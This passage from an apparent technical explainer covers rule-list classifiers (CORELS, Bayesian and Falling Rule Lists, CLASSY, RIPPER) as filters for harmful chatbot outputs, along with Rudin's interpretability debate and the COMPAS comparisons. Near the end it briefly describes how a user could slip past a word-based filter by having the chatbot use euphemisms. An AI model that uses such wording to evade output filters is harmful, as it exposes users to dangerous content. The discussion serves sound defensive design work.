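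A list with only a default rule allows everything and makes 100 mistakes. Suppose a greedy program keeps adding rules to the end of the list as long as each new rule removes more than ten mistakes. Its best first rule blocks outputs that name a dangerous pair and contain "add". That leaves 50 mistakes: 45 harmful outputs that get through and 5 false alarms. Blocking every output with a dangerous pair would instead leave 80 mistakes, and allowing warnings would leave all 100, because the default rule already allows them. No second rule helps, so the program stops at 50 mistakes. Blocking the remaining outputs with a dangerous pair would catch 25 harmful ones but add 55 false alarms.

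Two different rules reduce the number of errors to 20. The list first allows warnings and then blocks dangerous pairs, which catches 80 of the 100 harmful outputs with no false alarms. The greedy program never finds this list because the first rule achieves nothing by itself.

A program that can test for the absence of a feature needs only one rule here ("dangerous pair and no warning phrase"), and RIPPER can produce such rules. But many of the experiments described below used only conditions that require features to be present, so exceptions could be expressed only through the order of the rules.

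### Bayesian Rule Lists

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, argued that greedy construction makes lists and trees less accurate and harder to read. There are too many possible combinations of tests to search them all, so they first used a mining program to collect every combination that has no more than a set number of tests and occurs in at least a minimum share of the data. The learning program then only had to choose the list's conditions from this collection and put them in order.

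The minimum share must be chosen carefully when harm is rare. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful and the miner ignores any condition that matches fewer than 1% of outputs, it discards every condition that matches only harmful ones.

Bayesian Rule Lists starts by giving each possible list a prior probability that depends only on the list's size. The user chooses an expected number of rules, *L*, and a length of *m* rules gets a prior probability proportional to *L<sup>m</sup>*/*m*!. For *L* = 3, a length of three rules is about 277 times as probable as a length of ten. The same formula, with a different expected number, applies to the number of tests in each condition. Conditions with the same number of tests are equally probable.

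The likelihood then measures how well the list separates the labels. Each rule predicts a probability of harm instead of a single label. If a rule captures *h* harmful and *n* harmless outputs, it contributes the factor

*h*! *n*! / (*h* + *n* + 1)!

and the likelihood of the list is proportional to the product of these factors, including one for the default rule. (This is the version for two labels, with the setting that Letham and colleagues used, in which every probability of harm is equally plausible at the start.) A rule that captures ten harmful outputs and nothing else contributes 1/11. One that captures five of each contributes only 1/2,772.

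Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a number proportional to the list's probability given the data. For the 1,000 household outputs, the likelihood of the list that allows warnings first is about 10<sup>42</sup> times that of the greedy list, and no sensible prior could outweigh that. With this much data, the prior matters mainly when lists fit about equally well.

There are far too many lists to score each one, so the program samples them. It starts with a random list and repeatedly proposes a random change, either moving a rule, adding one from the collection, or removing one. It tends to accept changes that make the list more probable, but it sometimes accepts one that makes the list less probable, so it can move on from a list that no single change would improve. In the long run, it visits each list roughly in proportion to the list's probability. Letham and colleagues ran the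 procedure three times from different starting points, discarded the first half of each run, and checked that the runs agreed. Because the program can insert a rule anywhere, it can put "allow warnings" at the top of a list that already blocks dangerous pairs.

In the finished list, the probability of harm for a rule is (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *n* + 2), which for two labels is the same estimate that Clark and Boswell introduced into CN2. The list can also show how uncertain each probability is. This is the one that Letham and colleagues learned from data on the passengers and crew of the Titanic:

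| Rule | Chance of survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| If male and adult | 21% | 19%–23% |
| Otherwise, if 3rd class | 44% | 38%–51% |
| Otherwise, if 1st class | 96% | 92%–99% |
| Otherwise | 88% | 82%–94% |

The figure of 44% applies only to women and children in third class, because the first rule has already captured the men.

The main application was estimating the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Doctors do this with CHADS<sub>2</sub>, a scorecard that gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke or similar event. Its developers calibrated it on 1,733 patients. Letham and colleagues learned a list from 12,586 patients and 4,148 possible factors, and report that it was more accurate than the scorecard and as easy to interpret.

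In 2017, Yang and colleagues published Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists, which added mathematical bounds to the search and a fast software library for handling lists. CORELS uses the same library. But Angelino and colleagues point out that neither Bayesian method can measure how far its best list is from the best possible one.

### Falling Rule Lists put the riskiest cases first

On the Titanic list, the risk of death is 79% for the first rule, 56% for the second, 4% for the third, and 12% for everyone else. Because the risk rises again at the end, someone looking for the people at greatest risk cannot simply work down the list from the top. Wang and Rudin introduced Falling Rule Lists in 2015 to prevent this by requiring the estimated probability to decrease from each rule to the next.

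The three conditions from the household example can form such a list:

| Rule | Outputs captured | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pair and the word "add" | 60 | 55 | 92% |
| Otherwise, dangerous pair | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Otherwise | 860 | 20 | 2% |

This suits a team that reviews flagged outputs by hand. If reviewers have time for 60 outputs, they review those the first rule captures and find 55 of the 100 harmful ones. If they have time for 140, they also review those the second rule captures and find 80 in total. The team doesn't need to fit a new list when it grows or shrinks.

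The drawback is that exceptions can no longer come first. A falling list cannot begin by allowing warnings, because no warning in the sample is harmful, so the next rule would have a higher risk. With these three conditions, a falling list that has to either block or allow makes at least 50 mistakes. The greedy list also makes 50, and the list with the exception at the top makes 20. A company that wants both an exception and a falling order has to write the exception into the conditions.

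### The objective that CORELS minimises

CORELS scores a list by adding its error to a penalty for its length:

*R* = share of training examples with the wrong label + *λK*,

where *K* is the number of rules before the default rule and *λ* is a small number that the user chooses. With *λ* = 0.01, each rule costs as much as wrong labels on 1% of the data. The program gives each rule the most common label among the examples it captures.

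In the household sample, the empty list makes 100 mistakes in 1,000, so its objective is 0.100. The rule that blocks outputs with a dangerous pair and "add" captures 60 outputs, 55 of them harmful. It leaves 50 mistakes and adds 0.010 to the objective, which falls to 0.050 + 0.010 = 0.060. The two-rule list that first allows warnings makes 20 mistakes, so its objective is 0.020 + 0.020 = 0.040.

Three conditions can form only 16 lists, few enough to check by hand. Angelino and colleagues mined about 122 conditions from records of Florida defendants, and these conditions can form about 25 billion lists of exactly five rules. CORELS uses branch and bound, a method that builds lists rule by rule and discards a whole family of lists as soon as it can prove the best list is not among them.

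### How CORELS discards lists

The rules at the start of a list are called its prefix. When a prefix mislabels an output, no later rule can correct the mistake, because a list stops at the first match. Every list that begins with a given prefix therefore has an objective at least as high as the share of examples the prefix mislabels plus *λ* for each rule in the prefix. This sum is the prefix's lower bound.

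| Prefix | Mistakes in the prefix | Lower bound | Objective if the list ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow warnings | 0 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| Block dangerous pair with "add" | 5 | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| Block dangerous pair | 60 | 0.070 | 0.090 |

Suppose the best list so far has an objective of 0.060. CORELS can then discard every list that starts by blocking all dangerous pairs, since none of them can get below 0.070. With 122 conditions, discarding one first rule eliminates about 204 million lists of five rules. But CORELS keeps the prefix that allows warnings, even though it makes a worse list than no rules, because its lower bound is only 0.010. When CORELS extends this prefix with "block dangerous pair", it finds the list with an objective of 0.040. A greedy program judges a prefix by the last column of the table instead of by its lower bound.

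The bound also limits how long the lists can get. The prefix in the second row has a lower bound of 0.015, which is 0.025 below the new best objective. Each further rule raises the lower bound by at least 0.010, so CORELS never needs to extend this prefix by more than two rules.

Another bound is that each rule in an optimal list must correctly label at least a share *λ* of all the data. Otherwise, deleting the rule would lower the penalty by *λ* and raise the error rate by less than *λ*. With *λ* = 0.01 and 1,000 outputs, a rule that labels only nine outputs correctly cannot be in the optimal list. The miner can therefore skip every condition with support below *λ* without losing the optimal list.

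This argument does not work for falling rule lists. After a deletion, later rules capture the outputs the deleted rule used to capture, which can push a later rule's share of harm above an earlier rule's. The shorter list may no longer be a falling list. In 2018, Chen and Rudin published a search for falling lists that uses its own bounds.

CORELS also avoids working through different orders of the same conditions. "Allow warnings, then block dangerous pairs" and the reverse order both capture 180 outputs and leave the same 820 to later rules. The first order makes no mistakes on the 180, and the second makes 60. Any later rules will do equally well after either prefix, so CORELS needs to continue only with the first. It keeps a map of the best order found so far for each set of conditions. Angelino and colleagues calculate that this alone cuts the largest possible number of prefixes by a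 factor of about 360,000 for lists of up to ten rules from 1,000 conditions.

The last important bound comes from contradictory examples. If ten outputs meet exactly the same conditions and people have labelled seven harmful and three harmless, every list makes at least three mistakes on them. Rivest's algorithm fails on such data. CORELS counts the unavoidable mistakes among the examples that a prefix has not captured and adds them to its lower bound.

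CORELS keeps the surviving prefixes in a prefix tree. Each node is a rule, and the path from the root to a node gives a prefix, so lists that begin alike share nodes. Each node stores its prefix's lower bound. When CORELS adds a rule, it only has to count the mistakes on the outputs that the new rule captures. A queue determines which prefix to extend next, typically the one with the lowest bound. Whenever CORELS finds a better list, it deletes all branches whose bounds are now too high. When the queue is empty, the best list found is optimal.

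### Run times

On the Florida records, with *λ* = 0.005, CORELS examined about 28 million prefixes in about a minute. The researchers estimated that, without the bounds, checking every list of up to five rules would take nine hours and every list of up to ten rules 21 million years. The bound based on contradictory examples helped most here, because the records describe each defendant by a few facts, such as age, sex and prior offences, and many defendants share the same description. Without that bound, the program had not finished after running for more than two hours and using about 250 gigabytes of memory.

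On another dataset, 29,595 stops in which New York police frisked or searched someone, the map of orders was crucial. The search took about a minute with the map, and without it one run needed more than two days. The choice of *λ* also made a large difference on these data, with 46 conditions:

| *λ* | Time to find the best list | Total time including the proof | Rules in the best list |
|---|---|---|---|
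| 0.04 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds | 3 |
| 0.0025 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes | 6–10 |

CORELS found the best list long before it could prove it optimal. A user who stops the program early therefore often has the optimal list already, and the lowest remaining bound shows how much better any other list could be.

Angelino and colleagues aimed to handle problems with about 1,000 conditions and lists of up to ten rules, which they think is roughly the most a person can interpret. They expect difficulties when many relevant features are strongly correlated, because large parts of the search space then have similar bounds. Text features are often correlated, since a dangerous recipe tends to contain many telltale words.

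### What the certificate of optimality proves

When CORELS finishes, it has proved that no list made from the mined conditions has a lower objective on the training data, for the chosen *λ*, than the one it returns. If that list misses half of the harmful outputs, a company knows that a longer search would not improve the objective. It needs better conditions, more or better labels, a different objective, or another kind of classifier. With a greedy learner, the search may simply have missed a better list.

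The proof does not cover new outputs, and another list may do better on them. It also does not show that the labels are correct. If reviewers mislabelled a whole group of outputs in the same way, the optimal list may contain a rule that reproduces their mistake.

Several lists may tie for the best objective. Suppose that, in the household sample, another rule could capture 20 more outputs, 15 of them harmful. Adding it would prevent 15 misses and raise 5 false alarms, for a net reduction of ten mistakes. With *λ* = 0.01, the penalty for the extra rule would exactly cancel that gain, so the lists with and without it would have the same objective. CORELS would return only one of them, although an operator might have good reasons to prefer the other.

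In cross-validation, Angelino and colleagues trained the program on ten overlapping parts of each dataset and got nearly the same rules each time, sometimes in a different order. With smaller values of *λ*, the lists grew longer and differed more from one another. An auditor should therefore be more cautious about interpreting individual rules in a long optimal list than in a short one.

A proof of optimality is also harder to check than the list itself. Anyone can calculate a list's objective by counting its mistakes and rules, but to confirm that no other list is better, an auditor has to repeat the search or trust the program.

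### When harm is rare, the best list is empty

Now suppose that only 1 of the 1,000 outputs is harmful, and *λ* is still 0.01. The empty list makes one mistake, so its objective is 0.001. Any list with a rule has an objective of at least 0.010, even if it makes no mistakes. The optimal list therefore has no rules and allows every output, and CORELS can prove that this list is optimal.

The bound on single rules means that a blocking rule in an optimal list must correctly block at least 1% of all outputs. Only 0.1% of outputs are harmful, so no blocking rule can meet this requirement, however good its condition is or however much data is available.

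Lowering *λ* solves only part of the problem, because the objective counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Even with a tiny *λ*, blocking is worthwhile only if a rule catches more harmful outputs than harmless ones. A rule that finds most instructions for building weapons but is wrong two times out of three would never get into the list.

The remedy is to give the two kinds of mistake different weights. If a miss counts as much as *w* false alarms, the objective becomes

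*R<sub>w</sub>* = (*w* × misses + false alarms) / (*w* × harmful outputs + harmless outputs) + *λK*.

The denominator is the total weight of all the outputs. Angelino and colleagues say that Chen and Rudin's program for falling rule lists can use such class weights and that CORELS could too, but they do not work out this version of CORELS in their paper.

Take a million outputs with 1,000 harmful ones, and let *λ* = 0.01. A narrow rule catches 600 harmful outputs and raises 999 false alarms, and a wide rule catches 900 and raises 9,990. These are the objectives of three lists, with the lowest in each row in bold:

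| A miss counts as | No rules | Narrow rule only | Wide rule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | **0.001** | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 20 false alarms | 0.020 | **0.019** | 0.022 |
| 999 false alarms | 0.500 | 0.211 | **0.065** |

With a weight of 20, the narrow rule alone is optimal, but it beats the empty list by less than 0.001 (0.0188 against 0.0196). With a weight below about 10, even a rule that caught every harmful output with no false alarms would not offset its penalty.

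The user has to adjust *λ* along with the weight. In the middle row, the total weight is 1,019,000, so the penalty for each rule equals the penalty for 10,190 false alarms, or about 510 misses. A perfect rule that caught 500 harmful outputs would not get into the list. To admit a rule that catches ten harmful outputs without false alarms, *λ* has to fall to about 0.0002. The New York run times show how quickly the search can grow as *λ* gets smaller.

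In their own experiments, Angelino and colleagues dealt with rare cases by resampling. One of their datasets contained 325,800 police stops, and officers found a weapon in 3.3% of them. Judging by the sizes they report, the researchers repeated the stops with a weapon until these made up about half of each training set. They left the test sets unchanged. Repeating the rare cases has the same effect as giving them a class weight, here about 29.

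The resulting lists had about three to five rules. One list predicts a weapon if the police stopped someone because of a suspicious object. Otherwise it predicts a weapon for stops on public transport, no weapon for stops in public housing, a weapon for other stops in Manhattan, and no weapon elsewhere. It is a true rule list because the public housing rule makes an exception to the Manhattan rule. The researchers compared the lists to a scorecard that Goel and colleagues had proposed for the same task, which gives three points for a suspicious object and one each for a suspicious bulge and for sights or sounds of criminal activity. At a threshold of one point, officers using the scorecard would search more than 30% of the people in the data to find about as many weapons as the best list found by searching well under 25%. At higher thresholds, the scorecard found less than a quarter of the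 weapons, while every list found at least 40%.

Giving harmful and harmless outputs the same total weight suits this comparison better than it suits an output filter. With those weights and *λ* = 0.01, a rule offsets its penalty if it raises recall by at least two percentage points more than it raises the false positive rate. If 1,000 of a million outputs are harmful, the optimal list might include a rule that catches 40 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms, even though 99.6% of its flags would be wrong. A company should therefore base the weights on how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss.

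### Description length, samples and many labels

CORELS predicts one of two labels, although Angelino and colleagues say that extending it to more labels is straightforward. An output filter may need many labels, such as one for each category of harm. In 2020, Proença and van Leeuwen presented CLASSY, which learns rule lists by the minimum description length principle, the same general idea that determines when RIPPER stops. Under this principle, the best list is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to write down the list and, given the list, the labels of the training examples. The user therefore does not have to choose a penalty such as *λ*.

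This criterion works better for rare harm than counting mistakes does. Writing down the labels for a million outputs, 1,000 of them harmful, takes about 11,400 bits. After the wide rule separates out 10,890 outputs, including 900 harmful ones, it takes about 5,950 bits. Choosing one condition out of 1,000 adds only about ten bits, so the rule is clearly worth adding, even without class weights. Adding it also raises the likelihood in Bayesian Rule Lists, for the same reason.

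However, only 8% of the outputs that the wide rule captures are harmful, so if the program labelled each group by its majority, it would still allow every output in that group. With these methods, the program finds groups with different levels of risk, and the operator separately decides at what level to block an output or send it to a person.

For very large datasets, Pellegrina and Vandin's SamRuLe (2024) learns from a random sample and guarantees that the result is close to the best list for all the data. Such a guarantee follows if, for every possible list, the objective on the sample differs from the objective on the full data by at most *ε*. The best list on the sample then looks at most *ε* better than it really is, and the truly best list looks at most *ε* worse, so the list from the sample is at most 2*ε* worse than the best one.

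A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to every list at once) shows how large the sample has to be:

*m* ≥ (ln |*F*| + ln(2/*δ*)) / (2*ε*<sup>2</sup>),

where |*F*| is the number of possible lists and *δ* is the accepted chance of failure. With 122 conditions, two labels and up to three rules, there are about 28 million lists. For *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, about 104,000 examples are enough, no matter whether the full dataset has a million outputs or a billion. As with Rivest's guarantee, however, the margin has to be well below the share of harm. For *ε* = 0.0001, the same formula asks for about a billion examples, though more refined bounds can reduce these numbers.

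### Comparisons and newer programs

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, tested five programs that learn rule lists on 42 datasets with 2 to 11 labels. They gave each program the same budget for tuning. Two of the programs, RL-Net (2023) and NeuRules (2026), learn by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. NeuRules starts with soft versions of the tests, the conditions and the order of the rules, adjusts all of them together, and gradually hardens them into an ordinary list. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones:

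| Program | How it finds a list | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CLASSY | Description length | 68.6 |
| RIPPER | One rule at a time, then revisions | 66.6 |
| RL-Net | Gradient descent | 65.9 |
| CORELS | Search with proof of optimality | 65.9 |
| NeuRules | Gradient descent | 65.8 |

RIPPER, then 31 years old, scored slightly higher than CORELS. The proof that CORELS is optimal still holds, because it concerns the number of mistakes on the training data plus a penalty, not macro-F1 on new data. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, so a program whose objective ignores rare labels will score particularly badly. Each program's average covers only the datasets it completed, so differences of less than a point mean little.

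The result weakens the case against greedy learning. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez cite work on decision trees in which greedy methods often came close to the proven optimum, and they expect that consistently beating simple greedy methods with better search will be hard. A greedy program can fail badly, as in the example with the warnings, but such failures seem to be rare or small on ordinary datasets. For a safety filter, the short lists and the proof that come from searching over whole lists may be more valuable than any gain in accuracy.

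A large number of labels is a bigger problem for rule lists. In a test with 200 bird species, the programs received 112 human-named features, such as wing colour. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached a macro-F1 of about 44 to 46, while NeuRules reached 19 to 23 and RL-Net less than 4. A rule list needs at least one rule for each species, and the later rules depend on a long series of earlier ones.

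Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also found that the weights of rules matter more than how a program learns their conditions. A hundred random rules with learned weights scored higher than any published gradient-based rule learner in their comparison. Their own program, FLARE, therefore adds up the points of many short rules, which makes it closer to a scorecard than to a rule list.

*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) introduced another program, FERL, which can decline to answer. It learns a tree of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. If a rule applies with a strength of 0.9 and 90% of its training examples are harmful, it assigns 0.81 to "harmful", 0.09 to "harmless", and the remaining 0.10 to "don't know". The program keeps the label with the highest value and any other label whose value is lower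 by no more than the "don't know" value, so here it keeps only "harmful". At a strength of 0.3 and with 60% harmful examples, the values are 0.18, 0.12 and 0.70, so both labels remain and the program abstains. An output filter could send such cases to a person, including unfamiliar ones that a plain rule list would leave to its default rule.

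## The dispute over lost accuracy since 2018

Comparing rule learners does not show how much accuracy a company loses by using a rule list instead of another kind of model. Researchers often assume that a model people can read must be less accurate than one they cannot. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) called this a myth. Rudin has a stake in the matter because she helped develop Bayesian Rule Lists, Falling Rule Lists and CORELS.

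### Rudin's argument

Rudin denies that simpler models have to be less accurate, though she does not claim that they always do as well. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns make sense to a person, such as age or number of earlier offences. On such data, she writes, neural networks and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees) often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list if the data is carefully prepared. For raw image and sound data, she accepts that the choice of algorithm matters.

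She also argues that a readable model helps people improve the data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains, which a fixed benchmark cannot measure. She also cites a neural network for chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which describes the equipment, not the patient. An output filter could make a similar mistake if all its harmful training examples came from test prompts that share a stock phrase. In a rule list, the phrase would appear as a condition, where a reader could spot it.

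Rudin suspects that published comparisons exaggerate the advantage of complex models. Journals and conferences often reject papers that report little or no gain, so researchers tune their own method and neglect the simple ones they compare it with. The same incentive applies to researchers who publish new rule learners. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. One team instead submitted an interpretable model that added up the contributions of the features. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes, and the team won a prize.

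Rudin objects just as strongly to explaining a black box after the fact. The explanation usually comes from a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the black box's decisions. Its fidelity is how often it gives the same label as the black box. A surrogate with 90% fidelity misdescribes one decision in ten. An operator can detect those cases by comparing the labels, but it is harder to detect when the surrogate gives the same label for a different reason. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so a surrogate could imitate the model well with a rule about race, although the model does not use race.

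Rudin considers a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under that version, the developer of an output filter would publish the recall and false positive rate of a good rule list next to those of its guard model, and buyers could judge whether the difference justifies using a black box.

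### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It draws on more than 130 factors. Angelino and colleagues compared it with CORELS on the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. They split the data into ten parts and tested each list on the part that CORELS had not used for training. In most rounds, the best list differed in only one age limit from the three-rule list described earlier, which uses age, sex and prior offences.

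The lists predicted reoffending correctly in 66.5% of cases on average. COMPAS was correct in 66.0%, when a medium or high score was counted as a prediction of reoffending. Lists that used only age and prior offences did about as well. Angelino and colleagues also tested eight other algorithms, including random forests, RIPPER and two greedy decision-tree learners, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

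The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about complex models in general. Rudin points out that experts designed the score by hand and that, according to its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. COMPAS is therefore a black box because it is secret. The comparison shows that the secrecy and the long questionnaire did not make it more accurate. They may even make it less accurate in practice. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. If errors are independent, the share is about 73% for 130 answers and 3% for a list that needs three facts.

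The tie with random forests is better evidence for Rudin's claim, but it comes from a task on which no method does well. Predicting that nobody will reoffend is right in 54% of cases, and the best methods add about 12 percentage points. Angelino and colleagues say that current justice data do not support highly accurate predictions. If the records lack most of what determines the outcome, a few rules can capture most of the predictive information that remains. With harmful text, the necessary information is usually present, since a person who reads a chatbot's answer can usually tell a warning about bleach and ammonia from a suggestion to mix them, but it is difficult to write rules that extract it.

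A tie in this test also does not rule out differences that would matter to a filter. Each part of the data contained about 690 people, and accuracy varied between parts by about 1.8 percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce. The test could easily miss a true difference of one point. In a million chatbot outputs, one point is 10,000 verdicts. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, that is ten times the number of harmful outputs.

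Data on elections to the US House of Representatives has the opposite problem, in that the winner is too easy to predict. *SR4-Fit* (Krishnan and Hougen, 2026) takes rules from the trees of a random forest, gives each a weight and adds them up, which makes its model closer to a scorecard than to a rule list. With the smallest set of features, the model predicted the winning party in 99.9% of cases, compared with 99.5% for a random forest. But the features included the shares of registered Democrats and Republicans in each district, and every method in the test was right about 99% of the time, so a readable model had little accuracy to lose.

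Rule lists can lose much more accuracy on tasks between these extremes. In Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's test with 200 bird species, logistic regression scored about twice as high as the better of two rule-list programs. This is consistent with Rudin's claim, which is about interpretable models in general, because she counts logistic regression and other models that add up features among the simple ones. Where an interpretable model matches a black box, that model may be a scorecard, so a company that insists on a rule list may still lose accuracy because the rules are ordered and few.

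The Broward County test also shows that a rule list as accurate as COMPAS can make unequal error rates easier to explain. Both COMPAS and CORELS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Outsiders could only guess why COMPAS did so. The CORELS lists use only age, sex and prior offences, and the Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 earlier crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for the white defendants. People can still disagree about whether such a list is fair, but they can see the rules it uses.

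### Many good models for the same data

Rudin has a technical reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. For a given dataset, take the best model *h*\* in some class and all the models whose error is at most slightly higher:

{*h* : error(*h*) ≤ error(*h*\*) + *ε*}.

Many models that make different predictions often fit a finite dataset about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a model that people can read.

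She presents this as a conjecture about what usually happens. When very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy, as they did in Broward County, she takes that as a sign that the set is large. By the same reasoning, if neural networks do much better than every simple method on a task, there is less reason to expect a simple model among the best ones.

In *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) computed the whole set of near-best short rule lists for the Florida data. They allowed 64 conditions and at most two rules before the default, which gives about 33,000 possible lists. Their program extends CORELS, but it discards a prefix only when no list that begins with it can come within *ε* of the best error. In about 18 minutes it found 23,354 lists whose error was at most 15 percentage points above the best. That tolerance is loose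 enough to admit lists that are worse than having no rules, since the best list was wrong in 34.8% of the training cases and simply predicting that nobody reoffends, with no rules, was wrong in 44.8%.

The results for a tolerance of one point are more informative. In this much smaller set, one list disagreed with the best list about 11% of the defendants, and for 29% of the defendants, at least one list disagreed with the best list. Mata and colleagues also show two lists with accuracies of 62.5% and 60.9% that disagree about almost a third of the defendants. One uses juvenile felonies, the current charge and prior offences. The other has rules for men with a juvenile record and for people aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences.

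A defendant could therefore receive a clear reason for a prediction even though another list, nearly as accurate, would have predicted the opposite. Rudin considers having several such models an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes the most sense to them. She acknowledges that other researchers disagree. The choice can also have effects that accuracy does not measure. Mata and colleagues measured how much more often a list predicted reoffending for one racial group than for another. Some lists with an error rate within one percentage point of the best had a gap of 10 points, while some within seven points of the best had a gap of only two.

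All the models in this experiment were rule lists, so the experiment does not test whether rule lists can match black boxes. How much models disagree also depends on how hard the task is. With two labels, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the share of the data on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. This limit is about 70% for the Florida lists but about 0.1% for two output filters that each misclassify about 0.05% of outputs.

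But those few disagreements can include every harmful output. Suppose that 1,000 of a million outputs are harmful. One list blocks 500 of them, another blocks the other 500, and neither blocks any harmless outputs. Both lists are 99.95% accurate and differ on only 0.1% of outputs, but those are all the harmful ones. A company that compares filters with nearly equal accuracy should therefore count disagreements on harmful outputs separately. In this example, it could also combine the two lists' blocking rules and catch all 1,000.

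### Rules over words

Text has no ready-made columns, so someone has to decide what a rule's conditions test. The simplest choice is whether certain words occur, and these words are often a strong sign of abusive language. *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (Noever, 2018) compared 62 classifiers on Wikipedia comments, using 28 features of wording, emotion and style, and found that the most predictive feature was a simple list of bad words.

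Such a list works best when people label individual words. In *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), the task was to mark the toxic passages in programmers' comments on each other's code. Many of these passages contained well-known toxic words. Even under these favourable conditions, the word list reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.69 on the toxic text, while the best of five neural language models reached 0.88. In *J-Miner* (2026), toxicity rules based on literal words were also much weaker than rules based on a model's internal activations.

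Richer conditions can help. Gémes, Kovács and Recski (2022), in *Offensive Text Detection Across Languages and Datasets Using Rule-based and Hybrid Methods*, turned each post into a graph that shows who does what to whom. A program collected small patterns that occur often in these graphs and ranked them by how well they separate offensive posts from others, and the researchers chose the rules by hand. For example, the word "shame" occurred in more than 200 offensive posts, but a rule that looked for the word alone would also have flagged 43 harmless ones. When the rule also required the object of the shame to be something like "you", "media" or "government", it matched 103 offensive posts and only 8 harmless ones.

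All the rules that Gémes and colleagues wrote for offensive text give the same label, so they form a rule set, and adding a default rule would turn it into a list. They compared the rules with BERT, a small language model that they trained further on labelled posts. The table shows their results, using the BERT version with the highest macro-F1 on each test set. The false positive rates follow from the recall they report for non-offensive posts.

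| Test set | Classifier | Recall | False positive rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, HASOC 2021 | Rules | 45.1% | 11.0% | 67.7 |
| | BERT | 95.2% | 38.5% | 81.3 |
| German, HASOC 2020 | Rules | 28.3% | 1.0% | 72.7 |
| | BERT | 81.7% | 16.9% | 80.7 |
| German, GermEval 2021 | Rules | 9.7% | 3.0% | 58.6 |
| | BERT | 35.4% | 7.7% | 67.6 |

The rules score 8 to 14 points lower on macro-F1, mainly because they miss most of the offensive posts. But macro-F1 doesn't show how differently the two classifiers behave. On the German posts from 2020, BERT finds almost three times as many offensive posts as the rules but raises 17 times as many false alarms. If only 1 post in 1,000 were offensive and these rates stayed the same, about 3% of the rules' flags would be correct, compared with 0.5% of BERT's. Neither would be accurate enough to block text automatically, but reviewers would waste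 much less time on false alarms with the rules.

Rules may still be worse than BERT when harm is rare, because an operator could raise the threshold on BERT's score until its false positive rate also fell to 1%. At that setting, BERT might still catch more than 28% of the offensive posts. A fair test would compare recall at a fixed false positive rate that the operator can tolerate, and the macro-F1 scores in the table do not provide that comparison.

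Gémes and colleagues also report that rules can beat neural models trained on another dataset or language. On the English posts, their rules scored 67.7, and a multilingual BERT fine-tuned only on German posts scored 60.0. The rules had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had written them from English posts in the same collection. Still, the result suggests that rules could be useful when a new kind of harm appears and a company has a few examples but too few to train a model. Adding the rules to a well-trained BERT, so that either could flag a post, barely changed macro-F1.

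Current guard models set a higher standard than BERT. HaloGuard 1.0 reports missing just under 10% of harmful examples, with a false positive rate of about 4%. It uses other test data, so small differences would not be meaningful, but none of the three rule systems comes close to matching both rates at once. The rule systems were also tested on social media posts written by people. A chatbot's harmful answer, such as a recipe for a poison, may contain no insults or swear words, so word lists are likely to do even worse on such answers than on offensive posts.

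The graphs make the rules more precise but somewhat harder to audit. For the English posts, a neural network produces the graph, so whether a condition such as "the object of the shame is the government" is met depends on the network's output. A reader can understand the condition but cannot tell from the rule whether the network will find the right object in a given sentence.

Accuracy on text may also require many rules. Rudin thinks a large model can still give short explanations. Her example is a lender with hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan, so each applicant needs to see only the one that applied. An output filter with hundreds of blocking rules could likewise show which rule blocked each output. But the whole filter would be harder to read, so the company would lose some of the benefit of being able to inspect rules that have never fired.

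Readable rules may also be easier to get around. Rudin answers that if people can game a system, it was probably measuring the wrong things. Improving a credit score, for example, should make someone more creditworthy. That is a good answer for conditions that measure the harm itself, but not for those that test for words. A user can get past a word rule by persuading the chatbot to write "the whitener under the sink" instead of "bleach", even though the resulting gas is just as poisonous. A company can reduce this risk by showing the list to auditors without publishing it, though users can still discover some rules by trial and error.

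### Letting a list decide part of the traffic

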